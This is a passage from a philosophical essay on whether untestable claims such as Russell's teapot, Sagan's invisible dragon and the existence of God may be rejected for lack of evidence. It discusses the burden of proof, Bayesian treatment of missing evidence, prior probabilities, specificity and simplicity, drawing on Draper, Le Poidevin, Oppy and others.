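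The historian J. B. Bury had made the same point about forty years earlier. A defender of the doctrine of hell had told him that, absurd as it might seem, he could not disprove it. Bury asked his readers to imagine a planet of the star Sirius where donkeys speak English and spend their time discussing eugenics. Nobody could disprove that either. Anyone can invent endless claims of this kind, and nobody thinks they all deserve belief.

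Russell and Bury were answering people who said that a claim deserves respect until someone refutes it. To answer them, it is enough to show that one may doubt such a claim, as a person who suspends judgement does. Elsewhere in the article, Russell says he will not assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose, only that there is not a shred of evidence that it has one. He went further in a later remark, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, saying that he ought to call himself an agnostic but was for all practical purposes an atheist, and that he thought the Christian God no more probable than the gods of Olympus.

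Many atheists now use the teapot for this stronger purpose. If asked whether a teapot is orbiting the sun beyond the Earth, most people would say no, rather than that they had no view. These atheists argue that if that answer is reasonable, then one may reject a claim simply because there is no evidence for it, and a person who is neutral about God ought to be neutral about the teapot as well.

Plantinga replies that there is a great deal of evidence against the teapot. As far as anyone knows, a teapot could get into orbit round the sun only if some country launched it. No country able to do so would waste the money, and a launch would have been widely reported. (When Russell wrote, nobody had yet put anything into orbit.) Mark Sharlow, whose abstract appears in The Secular Frontier's blog post *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, calls the stronger use of the teapot circular because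 it treats people's confidence that there is no teapot as resting on nothing, when it rests on indirect evidence. The philosopher Eric Reitan similarly objects that a teapot is a physical object, so what people know about the physical world bears on whether one is there, whereas God is not supposed to be a physical object.

These critics are right about the teapot, and there is evidence against the donkeys too, since English developed in one part of one planet and donkeys here have shown no ability to learn it. So neither example shows that a lack of evidence is enough to justify disbelief. But the critics' point also weakens the common defence of strange claims that "you can't disprove it". Nobody can search all the space between the Earth and Mars for a teapot, yet what people know about rockets and governments makes it reasonable to be almost certain that there isn't one. A claim can be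 impossible to disprove and still have strong evidence against it, and many of the claims that people call untestable are only hard to check.

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, argues that an atheist has more to defend than someone who denies Russell's teapot. Two people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, but a theist and an atheist cannot, because the atheist is committed to there being some other explanation of why the universe exists and is the way it is.

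The difference is real, but it is less of a burden than it seems, because a person can think one explanation of an event very unlikely without having a better one. Someone who finds a coin on the pavement can doubt that a thief dropped it and have no idea who did. The difference also makes the symmetry argument harder to apply to God. If theism and atheism explain the world differently, the world may fit one better than the other, and the existence of God is then not strictly untestable.

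Furberg gives another reason for saying this in *Why god isn't really a teapot*. Nobody reports having met the teapot, but many people report having experienced God, and she sees no general reason to think they are lying. She holds only that their reports should make some difference to how justified the belief is, not that they prove it or even clearly give her a reason to believe. A reader objected under her post that if the number of reports were what counted, everyone ought to join whichever religion had the most. That is a good objection to counting reports, but it does not show that they are worthless as evidence. Their value depends on whether people would report such experiences just as often if there were no God.

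### The dragon in the garage

A teapot is too ordinary to be really untestable. The astronomer Carl Sagan's example in *The Dragon In My Garage* comes closer. Sagan says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage, but his visitor sees only a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to show her footprints, but Sagan says she floats. An infrared sensor would not detect her fire because it is heatless, and spray paint would not stick to her because she has no body. Sagan then asks how this dragon differs from no dragon at all.

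A claim can seemingly be true or false even if no observation could ever bear on it. In McGrath's case of the destroyed document, the political leader either ordered the torture or did not, and this remains so after all the evidence is gone. The case is a reason to doubt the view that untestable claims say nothing, which would leave nothing to believe, disbelieve or be neutral about.

Sagan first says that a scrupulously open-minded visitor can put the dragon claim on hold and return the Scottish verdict of "not proved", though Sagan adds that the present evidence is strongly against it. Later he imagines that several sane people report dragons in their own garages, that footprints appear only when no sceptic is watching, and that someone turns up with a burnt finger. In that case, he says, the only sensible approach is "tentatively to reject the dragon hypothesis" while staying open to new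 data, and to wonder why so many people share the delusion.

Sagan's claim "There is a dragon in my garage" was testable at first. It implied that a visitor would see a dragon on opening the door, and the visitor saw none. Sagan made the claim untestable afterwards, by adding a new condition each time a test threatened to refute it. Anyone who says that nothing counts against the dragon is overlooking that first failed test.

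### What the burden of proof settles

Many people would say that the burden of proof lies on whoever makes the claim. In *The Presumption of Atheism*, the British philosopher Antony Flew (1972) applies this principle to the existence of God. He compares the debate to an English criminal trial, in which the prosecution has to prove guilt and the defence need not prove innocence. Similarly, the theist must first explain without contradiction what the word "God" means, and then give sufficient reasons to think such a being exists. By "proof" Flew means any sufficient reason, not only a strict demonstration.

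Flew uses "atheism" in an unusual sense that covers both *positive* atheists, who assert that there is no God, and *negative* atheists, who are simply not theists. His presumption requires only that the debate start from negative atheism. He considers this even less committal than agnosticism, because an agnostic has already accepted that the idea of God makes sense.

Flew insists that the presumption is procedural. A court that presumes a defendant innocent need not believe that he is, and it can still convict him. George Joseph Smith was presumed innocent at his murder trial and found guilty, and nobody concludes that the court should have begun by presuming his guilt. *A Reply to Flew's "The Presumption of Atheism"* (1972) points out that a prosecutor can also respect the presumption while privately convinced that the defendant is guilty. Flew makes the same point about welfare, where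 the Labour leader Clement Attlee once objected to the assumption that applicants are frauds unless they prove otherwise. Flew answers that an office can require applicants to show that they are entitled to the money without assuming that most of them are cheats.

It is harder to say who should carry the burden of proof. Flew quotes the legal maxim that it lies on the person who affirms, not the one who denies, but notes that this does not help, because with a little ingenuity either side can be worded as an affirmation. A debating society could vote on a motion in favour of atheism as easily as on one in favour of God's existence. He concludes that a presumption is a policy, which people should judge by what they want from it. A country will presume innocence if it cares most about not convicting the innocent, and guilt if it cares most about never letting the guilty go. Flew himself starts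 from negative atheism because he takes the purpose of the inquiry to be knowledge, which requires grounds.

So the burden of proof determines who has to produce arguments and who wins the debate if nobody does, but not what anyone should believe afterwards. Flew says that until someone produces good grounds for belief in God, the reasonable position is that of the negative atheist *or the agnostic*. His presumption does not address whether one may go on to believe that God does not exist, so it does not conflict with the symmetry argument. Many atheists have no need to reject that argument, since they use "atheist" as Flew does, for someone who merely lacks belief in God. *Plantinga on the Alleged "Irrationality" of Atheism*, a post by an atheist on The Secular Frontier, points out that people who say "lack of evidence justifies atheism" often mean only that it justifies not believing in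 God, and Plantinga would agree with that.

Oppy thinks confusing rules for debating with rules for believing also explains why strong agnosticism is attractive. *Weak Agnosticism Defended* traces the demand for shared evidence to debate, where one can usefully appeal only to what all the participants accept.

### A rule for claims that something exists

Some philosophers have defended disbelief directly. Michael Scriven put the lack of evidence for God on a level with the lack of evidence for Santa Claus, and held that where there is no evidence for such a thing one should go beyond suspending judgement and disbelieve in it. Paul Draper, who wrote the *Atheism and Agnosticism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, examines a popular version of this reasoning, which Gutting has called the "no arguments" argument:

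1. If people have no good reason to believe in God, that in itself gives them a good reason to think that there is no God.
2. People have no good reason to believe in God.
3. So they have a good reason to think that there is no God.

Anyone who accepts the first premise has to give up the kind of agnosticism that says there is no good reason on either side, because the lack of a good reason on one side would itself be a good reason for the other. Draper asks what general principle could support the premise. The principle cannot be that a claim is probably false whenever there are no grounds for it. Someone about to toss a coin has no grounds for believing that it will land heads, but this is not a good reason to believe that it will land tails.

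A better candidate, which Draper attributes to McLaughlin, applies only to claims that something exists. If nothing supports the claim that there are goblins, that is a good reason to think that there are none. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson observed that people who speak of "proof" that there are no green goblins normally mean just this. The restriction neatly separates Plantinga's example from Russell's, since "the number of stars is even" says how many stars there are and does not introduce a new kind of thing. (One has to apply it with some common sense. "There is a whole number which, doubled, gives the number of stars" has the form of an existence claim too.)

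Draper, following Morris, objects that for many things we would have no evidence even if they existed. One example is intelligent life in a galaxy a hundred million light years away. The light reaching us from there now left when dinosaurs were alive, and no signal sent since then has had time to arrive. We would have no evidence of such beings even if the galaxy were full of them, so it would be foolish to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the galaxy is empty.

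Oppy argues against the rule with a version of the lottery. Sometimes a person has no evidence for any of many existence claims but knows that at least one of them is true. Suppose someone has hidden a coin in one of a hundred closed boxes. Under the rule, one should disbelieve that the coin is in box 37, and likewise for every other box, while knowing that it is in one of them. Oppy thinks one should hold only that each such claim is very unlikely, and he says the same about intelligent beings on the fifth planet of the star Vega.

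Even if a defender of the rule could accept all hundred disbeliefs, the rule would give the wrong reason for them. The coin is unlikely to be in box 37 because it could equally be in any of the other ninety-nine. If there were only two boxes, we would still have no evidence about box 1, but the probability that it held the coin would be one half.

Draper suggests a narrower principle. If we would expect to have grounds for believing an existence claim were it true, then the absence of those grounds is a good reason to think it false. This explains why it is reasonable to deny that goblins exist or that there is an elephant in the kitchen, and it gives the right answer about distant galaxies. Using the principle to support atheism requires adding that God would probably have provided convincing evidence. The argument then becomes the argument from divine hiddenness, which is more demanding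 and counts only against gods that would want people to know about them.

### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Draper's principle follows from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, and the rule also shows how much the missing evidence should count. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that might have turned up. The probability that H is true and E is missing can be worked out in two ways. One can start with the probability of H and multiply by the chance that E is missing if H is true, or one can start with the probability that E is missing and multiply by the probability of H in that case. Both products are the same number, so

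P(H | no E) × P(no E) = P(no E | H) × P(H),

where the bar means "given". The same equation holds for "H is false". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(no E) and leaves

P(H | no E) / P(not-H | no E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(no E | H) / P(no E | not-H)].

The left side gives the odds on H after one has looked for E and not found it. The first bracket gives the odds beforehand. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If E turns up with probability *a* when H is true and *b* when H is false, the likelihood ratio for missing evidence is (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*). This is less than 1 exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. So missing evidence counts against a claim whenever the evidence was more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false.

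The size of the effect varies widely. Suppose a householder starts with a prior probability of 0.5 that there are mice in the kitchen. If there are mice, a search will turn up droppings with probability 0.9. If there are none, it will still turn up something that looks like droppings with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 such kitchens, 500 have mice, and the search finds nothing in 50 of them. The other 500 have no mice, and the search finds nothing in 450. So 50 of the 500 kitchens where the search finds nothing have mice, and a householder who finds nothing should lower their credence from 0.5 to 0.1.

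Now suppose the question is whether a small, soft-bodied animal lived in some region half a billion years ago, again with a prior of 0.5. Such animals rarely leave fossils. The chance that someone would have reported one by now is 0.02 if the animal lived there and 0.01 if it did not, since researchers occasionally misidentify a specimen. Out of 1,000 cases, no one has reported a fossil in 490 of the 500 where the animal lived there and in 495 of the 500 where it did not. The lack of a reported fossil therefore lowers the credence only slightly, from 0.5 to 490/985, or about 0.497.

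If someone did find a fossil in the second case, the credence would rise to 0.67, because a find is twice as likely if the claim is true. This is consistent with the tiny fall when no fossil is found. Read the Sequences, a site that publishes Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, explains that the prior must equal the average of the credences one might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. A small chance of a large rise therefore balances a large chance of a tiny fall. People who say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" are strictly wrong in a case like this, but for practical purposes they are nearly right.

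After a hundred independent searches, each with the same figures and each finding nothing, the credence would fall to about 0.27. But if the rock in that region destroys soft tissue, the searches would all have failed for the same reason, and the hundredth would add almost no evidence beyond the first.

Geologists and palaeontologists nevertheless often argue from missing evidence when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, takes this as an objection to the probabilistic account and proposes that these arguments are worthwhile because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses, such as whether the evidence would have survived. That seems a fair description of why scientists find them useful, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence made the original hypothesis much less probable. Researchers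 who investigate whether the rocks could have preserved a fossil are finding out what *a* is.

The calculation also shows why the dragon is so unlikely. Suppose the visitor starts with a generous one chance in a thousand that there is a dragon in the garage, and thinks that one dragon in a hundred would be invisible. Seeing an empty garage rules out the visible ones, which leaves about one chance in 100,000. Sagan's explanation that the dragon is invisible does not raise that chance again. If one invisible dragon in ten floats, the undisturbed flour reduces it to one in a million. Once the dragon is fully untestable, no further test can lower the chance, but it is already tiny.

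Believers sometimes make predictions of this kind about God. Plantinga told Gutting that if theism is true, then very likely there is something like a *sensus divinitatis*, John Calvin's term for an inborn tendency to form beliefs about God. The philosopher Keith Parsons, whom The Secular Frontier quotes, uses Bayes' rule to turn this into an argument for atheism. If God's existence makes such a sense very likely, and the evidence suggests that people's belief in God comes from somewhere else, then God probably does not exist, unless his existence was very probable to begin with. The weak point is the premise that the sense is missing. Calvin's followers can say that sin has damaged it, which lowers *a*, the chance that anyone would notice it working. The more damage they allow, the less its apparent absence counts against God, and the less they can claim that God's existence would make such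 a sense evident.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, apply the same mathematics to missing arguments. Suppose a person does not know how many good arguments there are for a claim, but thinks that the more there are, the likelier the claim is to be true and the likelier it is that someone has found one. Suppose also that, if they knew the number, the failure to find any would tell them nothing more about whether the claim is true. Eva and Hartmann prove that, under these assumptions, failing to find a good argument lowers the probability of the claim. They accept that the proof applies equally to the opposite claim, so failing to find a good argument against God's existence raises the probability that God exists, and a person should take both failures into account. Someone who has looked equally hard on both sides, and expected good arguments to be equally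 easy to find, should be as confident in the claim as before if they find none on either side.

They make an exception for cases where a person has no beliefs about possible arguments on the other side. Hanson, for example, thought that the case against a thing's existence is the lack of a case for it, so there are no separate arguments against it to look for. This exception is hard to defend for God, since philosophers have offered several independent arguments against God's existence, the most familiar of which is based on the amount of suffering in the world.

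### What happens when nothing can count

For a strictly untestable claim, *a* and *b* are equal for any possible evidence. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in the claim stays there, as does someone who starts at 0.0001, however much evidence they gather.

The third step of the symmetry argument is therefore correct, since no observation supports an untestable claim or counts against it. The second step is mistaken in saying that one may reject a claim only if the evidence supports its being false. That would be true if every claim started out as likely as its denial, as "the number of stars is even" does. But if a claim starts out with a probability of one in a million, one can think it almost certainly false without any evidence against it and without going beyond what one knows.

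An evidentialist may answer that whatever makes a claim improbable at the start, such as its complexity or what people know about similar cases, should count as evidence. This use of the word is acceptable, and it preserves the principle that one may reject a claim only on evidence. But it also means that there can be evidence against an untestable claim even though no observation bears on it directly, so the symmetry argument fails at the third step instead of the second.

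This explains why people are right to reject the five-minute world and right not to take a side on the stars, though no observation will settle either question. It also shows that the parties to the dispute about God, once they agree about the evidence, disagree about how probable God's existence was beforehand. Garvey complains that the teapot analogy assumes atheism is more plausible before anyone looks at the evidence. The atheist on The Secular Frontier, like Plantinga, rejects the argument from lack of evidence, but says that theism has a lower prior probability than naturalism, roughly the view that nature is all there is. If that is right, the atheist has less to prove than the theist; otherwise, Plantinga's comparison with the stars may be fair. Anyone who rejects an untestable claim, or insists on being neutral about it, therefore needs a reason for their view of how probable it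 was before the evidence came in.

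## How probable is a claim before there is any evidence?

Prior probabilities matter more for untestable claims than for most other questions. Two detectives who begin with different suspicions will usually come to agree if they find enough fingerprints and witnesses, but no evidence could lead two people to agree if they begin by assigning different probabilities to the claim that the world began five minutes ago.

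Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, argues that nobody can avoid priors, the probabilities that claims have before any evidence arrives. Suppose the first five cars that go past are all red. It would be silly to be certain that the next one will be red too. To say how confident one should be, one needs some idea of how common red cars were likely to be in the first place. Anyone who states a final probability also commits themselves to a prior. If someone thinks, after considering the evidence, that God's existence is 50% likely, and that the evidence is ten times as likely if God exists as if God does not, they must have started at odds of one to ten, a prior of about 0.09.

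### Even odds

The simplest way to set a prior is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer one to another. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), mentions an early statement of it in a 1678 memorandum by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who thought metaphysics could prove it.

The principle is often plainly right. If only the gardener, the butler and the cook could have committed a murder, and there is no other evidence, each deserves a probability of about one third. Someone who felt sure it was the gardener would be making a mistake, and Schwarz asks in *Simplicity and indifference* what rule they would be breaking if not this one. The principle has also predicted the results of experiments. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines, two needle-lengths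 apart, would cross a line. If all positions and angles are equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 0.32, and people who have tried it report results close to that.

A careless use of the principle gives every claim and its denial a probability of 1/2 each. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, shows the mistake with a die. Someone who splits their credence evenly between "it will land on one" and "it will not" gives "one" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, every other face also gets 1/2. The six probabilities then add up to 3, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one face will land upwards. "Not a one" covers five outcomes, so it should get five times the credence of "one". The denial of a theory about the origin of the universe likewise covers every rival theory.

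Listing the possibilities properly is not always enough to settle how to divide credence among them, because there can be several equally good lists. Van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. How probable is it that a given cube has an edge of at most 1 cm?

- Edge lengths run from 0 to 2 cm, and the lengths up to 1 cm make up half of that range. The probability is 1/2.
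- Face areas run from 0 to 4 square centimetres. A cube with an edge of at most 1 cm has a face of at most 1 square centimetre, which is a quarter of the range. The probability is 1/4.
- Volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, and the same cubes have volumes of at most 1 cubic centimetre. The probability is 1/8.

All three calculations are about the same cubes, so someone who spreads their credence evenly over the lengths spreads it unevenly over the volumes, putting half of it on the smallest eighth of the range. Knowing how the factory works would settle which answer is correct. If it cut the edges to random lengths, with every length equally likely, 1/2 would be right, but the principle was supposed to give an answer without that knowledge.

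Some mathematicians and physicists, including Henri Poincaré and E. T. Jaynes, hoped to rescue the principle by using what the problem leaves open, such as whether lengths are measured in centimetres or inches. Only one way of spreading credence is unaffected by a change of units. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so an edge between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. This works well for some questions. If the edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The face area is then between 1 and 9 cm², and the probability that it is at most 4 cm² is log 4 / log 9, which is also 0.63.

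The equal-ratios rule fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, because it gives two different probabilities that at least half of the mixture is water. The probability is about 0.27 if the rule is applied to water's share of the glass, but 0.5 if it is applied to the ratio of water to wine. Van Fraassen concludes that the principle is useful as a reminder to look for symmetries but cannot fix probabilities before any facts are known.

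Schwarz describes another failure, which would prevent people from learning from experience. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens in the world and the first 100 people see are black. Most people would become fairly confident that the rest are black too. But if every possible arrangement of black and white ravens is equally probable at the start, each unseen raven still has a one in two chance of being black, whatever colour the others are. The probability that the remaining 900 are all black is then one in 2<sup>900</sup>, a number with 271 digits.

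These problems don't arise for Plantinga's question of whether the number of stars is even. One can spread credence over the possible totals uniformly, by equal ratios, or in a hump around 200 billion, and the probability of an even total is still almost exactly one half. Unlike the answer about the cubes, this answer doesn't depend on choosing the right list of possibilities.

### Why details lower the probability

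The claim that the galaxy contains exactly 212,345,678,901 stars has a probability of around one in a few hundred billion on any of those ways of spreading credence, even though nobody has evidence against that particular number. Almost all the credence goes to its denial, so it would be absurd to be neutral because nobody has counted.

Robin Le Poidevin, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, holds that the more a claim rules out, the lower its prior probability, according to the blog post *There is no presumption of atheism* (2011), which quotes his book on agnosticism at length. For example, a pack of 52 cards can be arranged in about 10<sup>68</sup> ways. The claim that a shuffled pack is sorted by suit is true of about 10<sup>40</sup> of them. The claim that it is sorted by suit and each suit runs in ascending order is true of only 24.

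Two claims together are never more probable than either one alone. A ghost in the attic is improbable, and the ghost of a left-handed Welsh sailor is even less probable. The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If a story has ten independent details, each with a probability of 1/2, the probability that all ten are true is 1/1,024.

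Adding a detail to a claim lowers its probability only slightly if the rest of the claim makes that detail likely. Miller's example is the claim that God exists and there is an afterlife. If God's existence would make an afterlife 90 per cent likely, the combined claim is nearly as probable as God's existence alone. If God's existence gives no special reason to expect an afterlife, the combined claim may be far less probable. Theologians who argue that it would be fitting for God to become human are, in effect, trying to reduce how much that detail lowers the probability of their claim. Miller thinks the existence of God is a simple hypothesis, but still gives any particularly elaborate version of it a prior probability below 0.5, and probably well below.

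Details of this kind also explain why many untestable claims are improbable. If the universe is old, we should expect fossils and people who remember their childhoods, but "the universe began five minutes ago" gives no reason to expect either. Anyone who makes that claim has to add each of them as a separate detail to fit what people observe. These additions make the claim impossible to refute, but they also make it very improbable.

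### Draper's low priors argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Draper applies this reasoning to God. Some agnostics hold that the evidence about God is mixed or missing and conclude that God's existence has a middling probability. Draper answers that mixed or missing evidence leaves a claim's probability unchanged, and that the existence of the God of traditional theism was very improbable to begin with. His target is what he calls *omni-theism*, the claim that there is an eternal, non-physical creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. He compares it with *source physicalism*, the claim that the physical world existed before any minds and caused them to exist.

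1. The total evidence does not favour omni-theism over source physicalism.
2. Before any evidence, source physicalism is many times more probable than omni-theism.
3. So source physicalism is many times more probable than omni-theism, all things considered.
4. So omni-theism is very probably false.

The last step does not require source physicalism to be true, or even probable. The two claims cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If one is a hundred times as probable as the other, the less probable one has a probability of at most 1 in 101. Draper compares this to a race in which a runner who finishes far behind another has lost badly, even if a third runner won.

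Draper defends the first premise by saying that people who argue for God from nature often cite a general fact and leave out more specific ones. He grants that consciousness is more likely if a mind made the world, but says that conscious states depend heavily on events in the brain, which is more likely if the physical world came first. Similarly, a God who wanted intelligent life would have a reason to adjust the constants of physics to allow it, but then it is surprising that the universe does not seem full of such life. A theist may weigh these facts differently. If omni-theism were strictly untestable, the first premise would need a different defence, since source physicalism might still fit the evidence worse than omni-theism's other rivals do.

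To defend the second premise, Draper compares source physicalism with the reverse view, *source idealism*, on which minds came first and caused the physical world. The two are equally specific, involve the same kinds of things and differ only about which caused which. He therefore applies the principle of indifference and takes them to be equally probable. But omni-theism is only one version of source idealism. It adds that there was a single mind, which was all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. If any of these additions is false, so is omni-theism. Suppose that source physicalism and source idealism each have a prior of 0.4, and that omni-theism accounts for a hundredth of source idealism's share. Omni-theism's prior is then 0.004.

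The hundredth is only an illustration, and Draper gives no figure of his own. Critics dispute both the comparison and the size of the share. Wilson (2018), in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, argues that considerations about what is fundamental mean Draper needs to do more to show that the mirror images are equally probable. Others deny that omni-theism is a long list of separate additions. Swinburne holds that God has one basic property, limitless power to act on intentions, from which the rest follow. Such a being could know whatever it chose to know, and would have no stray desires leading it away from what is good. He also thinks that calling this power limitless is not especially risky, just as it is simpler to suppose that a particle has zero mass than a mass of 0.34127 units.

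Poston defends a similar conclusion without relying on simplicity. If a theory's basic fact includes a particular finite limit, such as two gods each with a specific amount of power, that limit seems to need further explanation, and Poston counts this against the theory. On this test only three kinds of theory remain plausible: theism, atheism and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Poston gives each a sizeable prior, perhaps a third, or a tenth if there turn out to be more candidates. Theism would then have most of source idealism's prior probability, and Draper's second premise would be false.

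It is hard to see why a limit is unlikely to exist just because people would like it explained. Dividing credence equally among three theories also raises the problem of the die again, since each is a family of theories that could be divided differently. Draper offers another rival, *aesthetic deism*, which passes Poston's test about as well as theism does. It is the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing creator exists who cares more about making a beautiful or interesting world than about the welfare of its creatures. If this is as probable as omni-theism beforehand, neither can have a prior above one half, however simple limitless power may be. Swinburne would reply that an all-knowing being automatically wants what is morally best, so aesthetic deism has to add a bad desire. This reply works only if knowing that something is good is enough to make one want it, which many philosophers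 deny.

Even if Draper's argument succeeds, it counts only against specific claims. Without the additions, only source idealism remains, which Draper considers as probable as source physicalism before any evidence. The argument also doesn't count against a God who emerged from the physical world. Draper borrows Jeanine Diller's distinction between *local* atheism, which denies one sort of God, and *global* atheism, which denies them all. He argues only for local atheism, and says that very few atheists have considered enough ideas of God to have good reason for global atheism.

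Because of the lottery paradox, showing that a claim is very probably false also isn't enough to show that one may disbelieve it. Draper thinks the inference is defensible. People who know they make mistakes may reasonably hold each of their many beliefs, but should not believe that all of them are true, so Draper accepts that reasonable beliefs cannot always be combined into a single reasonable belief. Oppy finds that unacceptable.

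### Le Poidevin's case for having no answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Le Poidevin argues that nobody can say whether theism or atheism has the higher prior probability. His argument does not move from "not certain" to "50/50 chance either way", an inference he calls the "agnostic fallacy" in *What is the point of agnosticism?* (2010).

1. There is no firm basis for judging that theism or atheism is the more probable before any evidence.
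2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours either.
3. So there is no firm basis for judging that either is the more probable overall.
4. So nobody knows which is true.

Le Poidevin deliberately keeps his theism vague. He calls it absurd to suppose that God wears a red bow tie with white spots, and he defines God only by three roles: the intentional cause of the universe, the ultimate source of love and the ultimate source of moral knowledge. *There is no presumption of atheism* reports that, on his account, atheists say nothing fills the first role and different things fill the others. For example, love might come from the drive to reproduce, and moral "knowledge" might be a useful delusion. Adding details to either position lowers its prior probability. Le Poidevin finds that theism and atheism begin "on pretty much the same footing", so both sides have to argue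 for their positions.

This comparison omits the possibility that a being made the universe on purpose but has nothing to do with love or morality, in which case neither side, so described, would be right. If atheism is instead simply the denial of Le Poidevin's theism, it includes that possibility and gains its probability. Someone who gives even odds to "something made the universe on purpose" must then give less than even odds to Le Poidevin's theism, unless they are certain that such a maker would also be the source of love and moral knowledge. Le Poidevin can reply that there is no firm basis for even odds on that vaguer claim either. This would preserve his first premise, but it makes his position a refusal to give any number. The philosophers who represent such a state of mind by a range of probabilities would find that refusal natural.

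Draper accepts both premises for the sake of argument and attacks the step to the third line. One may have no idea how theism compares with atheism in general, because atheism includes so many different theories, and still be able to compare theism with one of them, such as reductive physicalism, roughly the view that minds are nothing over and above physical things. Suppose there is firm reason to think that theism's prior probability is at most ten times that of reductive physicalism, and that the total evidence is a thousand times more probable if reductive physicalism is true than if theism is. Then reductive physicalism is at least a hundred times as probable as theism, so theism is very probably false.

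This objection works only if evidence affects how probable the claim is. For a strictly untestable claim it doesn't, so if one has no firm basis for comparing the priors, one has none for comparing the final probabilities either. Le Poidevin's step from the first two lines to the third is therefore secure for untestable claims, and the remaining dispute is whether the priors are as obscure as he says.

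### Is simplicity a guide to truth?

Draper also thinks that Le Poidevin's defence of his first premise is incomplete, because specificity may not be the only thing that affects a prior. In the raven example, simplicity seems to matter too. "All 1,000 ravens are black" is exactly as specific as any other complete list of colours, such as "the first 100 are black and the other 900 are white". But anyone who takes sightings of black ravens as evidence that the rest are black must have given the all-black claim a higher prior than most of its rivals, and the obvious difference is that it is simpler.

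Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A theory is *parsimonious* if it assumes few things, and above all few kinds of thing, and *elegant* if it can be stated briefly. Scientists readily accept billions more atoms that nobody will ever detect, but want good evidence before they accept a new kind of particle. Miller says that this preference for parsimony is why people think, before looking at any evidence, that there are probably no unicorns, and that the disputes about teapots and the burden of proof depend on the same judgement.

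Elegance is difficult to measure without favouring a particular language. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. In Poston's version, an emerald is grue if it is green and sampled before 2050, or blue and not sampled before 2050. Every emerald sampled so far is green, and so also grue. If all emeralds are grue, those first sampled from 2050 on will be blue, which nobody believes. "All emeralds are grue" looks more complicated than "All emeralds are green", but only because English has a short word for green.

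Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, made simplicity precise by treating a hypothesis as a computer program that produces the data, and giving shorter programs higher priors. The claim that all the ravens are black gets a higher prior this way, because a short program can print "black" 1,000 times. But a program's length depends on the programming language. Schwarz thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, but admits not knowing how to define it. Even with such a language, Miller finds it hard to see how anyone could translate "God exists" into it objectively.

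Oppy doubts whether simplicity has anything to do with truth. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended* he considers a theist who says that an all-knowing God is a simpler hypothesis than a creator who knows a great deal but not everything. The strong agnostic, he says, can reply that the second creator may be hard to describe only in the notation people use now, and that the probability of a claim should not depend on notation. People have good practical reasons to prefer simple theories, which are easier to use and check. But on this view they turn to simplicity precisely when the evidence does not show which theory is more likely to be true.

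This view is hard to maintain in general. If simplicity, or something like it, never made a claim more probable, a person would have no reason to expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. "Convenient" is a poor description of that expectation, since people stake their lives on similar ones. *Simplicity and natural theology* argues that whatever is right about simplicity comes from a more basic virtue it calls coherence, which could replace simplicity. Oppy's doubt is much stronger when it concerns theories of everything, because expecting ravens and emeralds to go on as before doesn't show us how to compare a limitless mind with an eternal universe.

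The dispute about whether God is simple supports this. Richard Dawkins argues that a being able to design the world and know everything in it must be at least as complex as the world, and therefore very improbable. Le Poidevin answers that a language allows a virtually limitless number of sentences with only a few letters and rules, and that God's knowledge might likewise be endlessly complex but come from a simple nature. This shows that Dawkins has not proved his point, but it gives no reason to think that God's nature is like that. On questions this large, it seems reasonable to give simplicity some weight and to distrust anyone who is very sure how much weight it deserves.

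### Where the symmetry argument holds

The symmetry argument is sound when a claim and its denial are about equally specific and neither is clearly simpler. The stars are the clearest case. "Minds came before matter" and "matter came before minds" may be another such pair, although they leave out other possibilities. Being neutral between them therefore means favouring neither over the other, which need not mean giving each a probability of one half. With claims like these, someone who rejects one answer for lack of evidence has no better case than someone who accepts it.

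The argument is unsound when one side makes a detailed claim and the other only denies it. "The galaxy contains exactly 212,345,678,901 stars" and "an invisible, floating, heatless dragon lives in the garage" could each be false in far more ways than they could be true. One can therefore disbelieve them, or at least be nearly certain they are false, without any evidence against them. This holds however many people believe the claim and however respectable it is. The denial loses this advantage if it adds details of its own. Someone who says that there is no God has less to defend than someone who adds that the universe is one of infinitely many, all of them eternal.

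Religious claims can fall on either side of this line, and the same person often makes both kinds. A believer may defend the bare idea that something lies behind the universe, to which neutrality is a reasonable reply. The same believer may also worship a God with a particular character and history, and that belief depends much more on evidence. Oppy points out that the bare idea cannot support a religious life, because it leaves open whether the creators deserve any thanks.

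## Is holding no opinion the same as giving a probability of one half?

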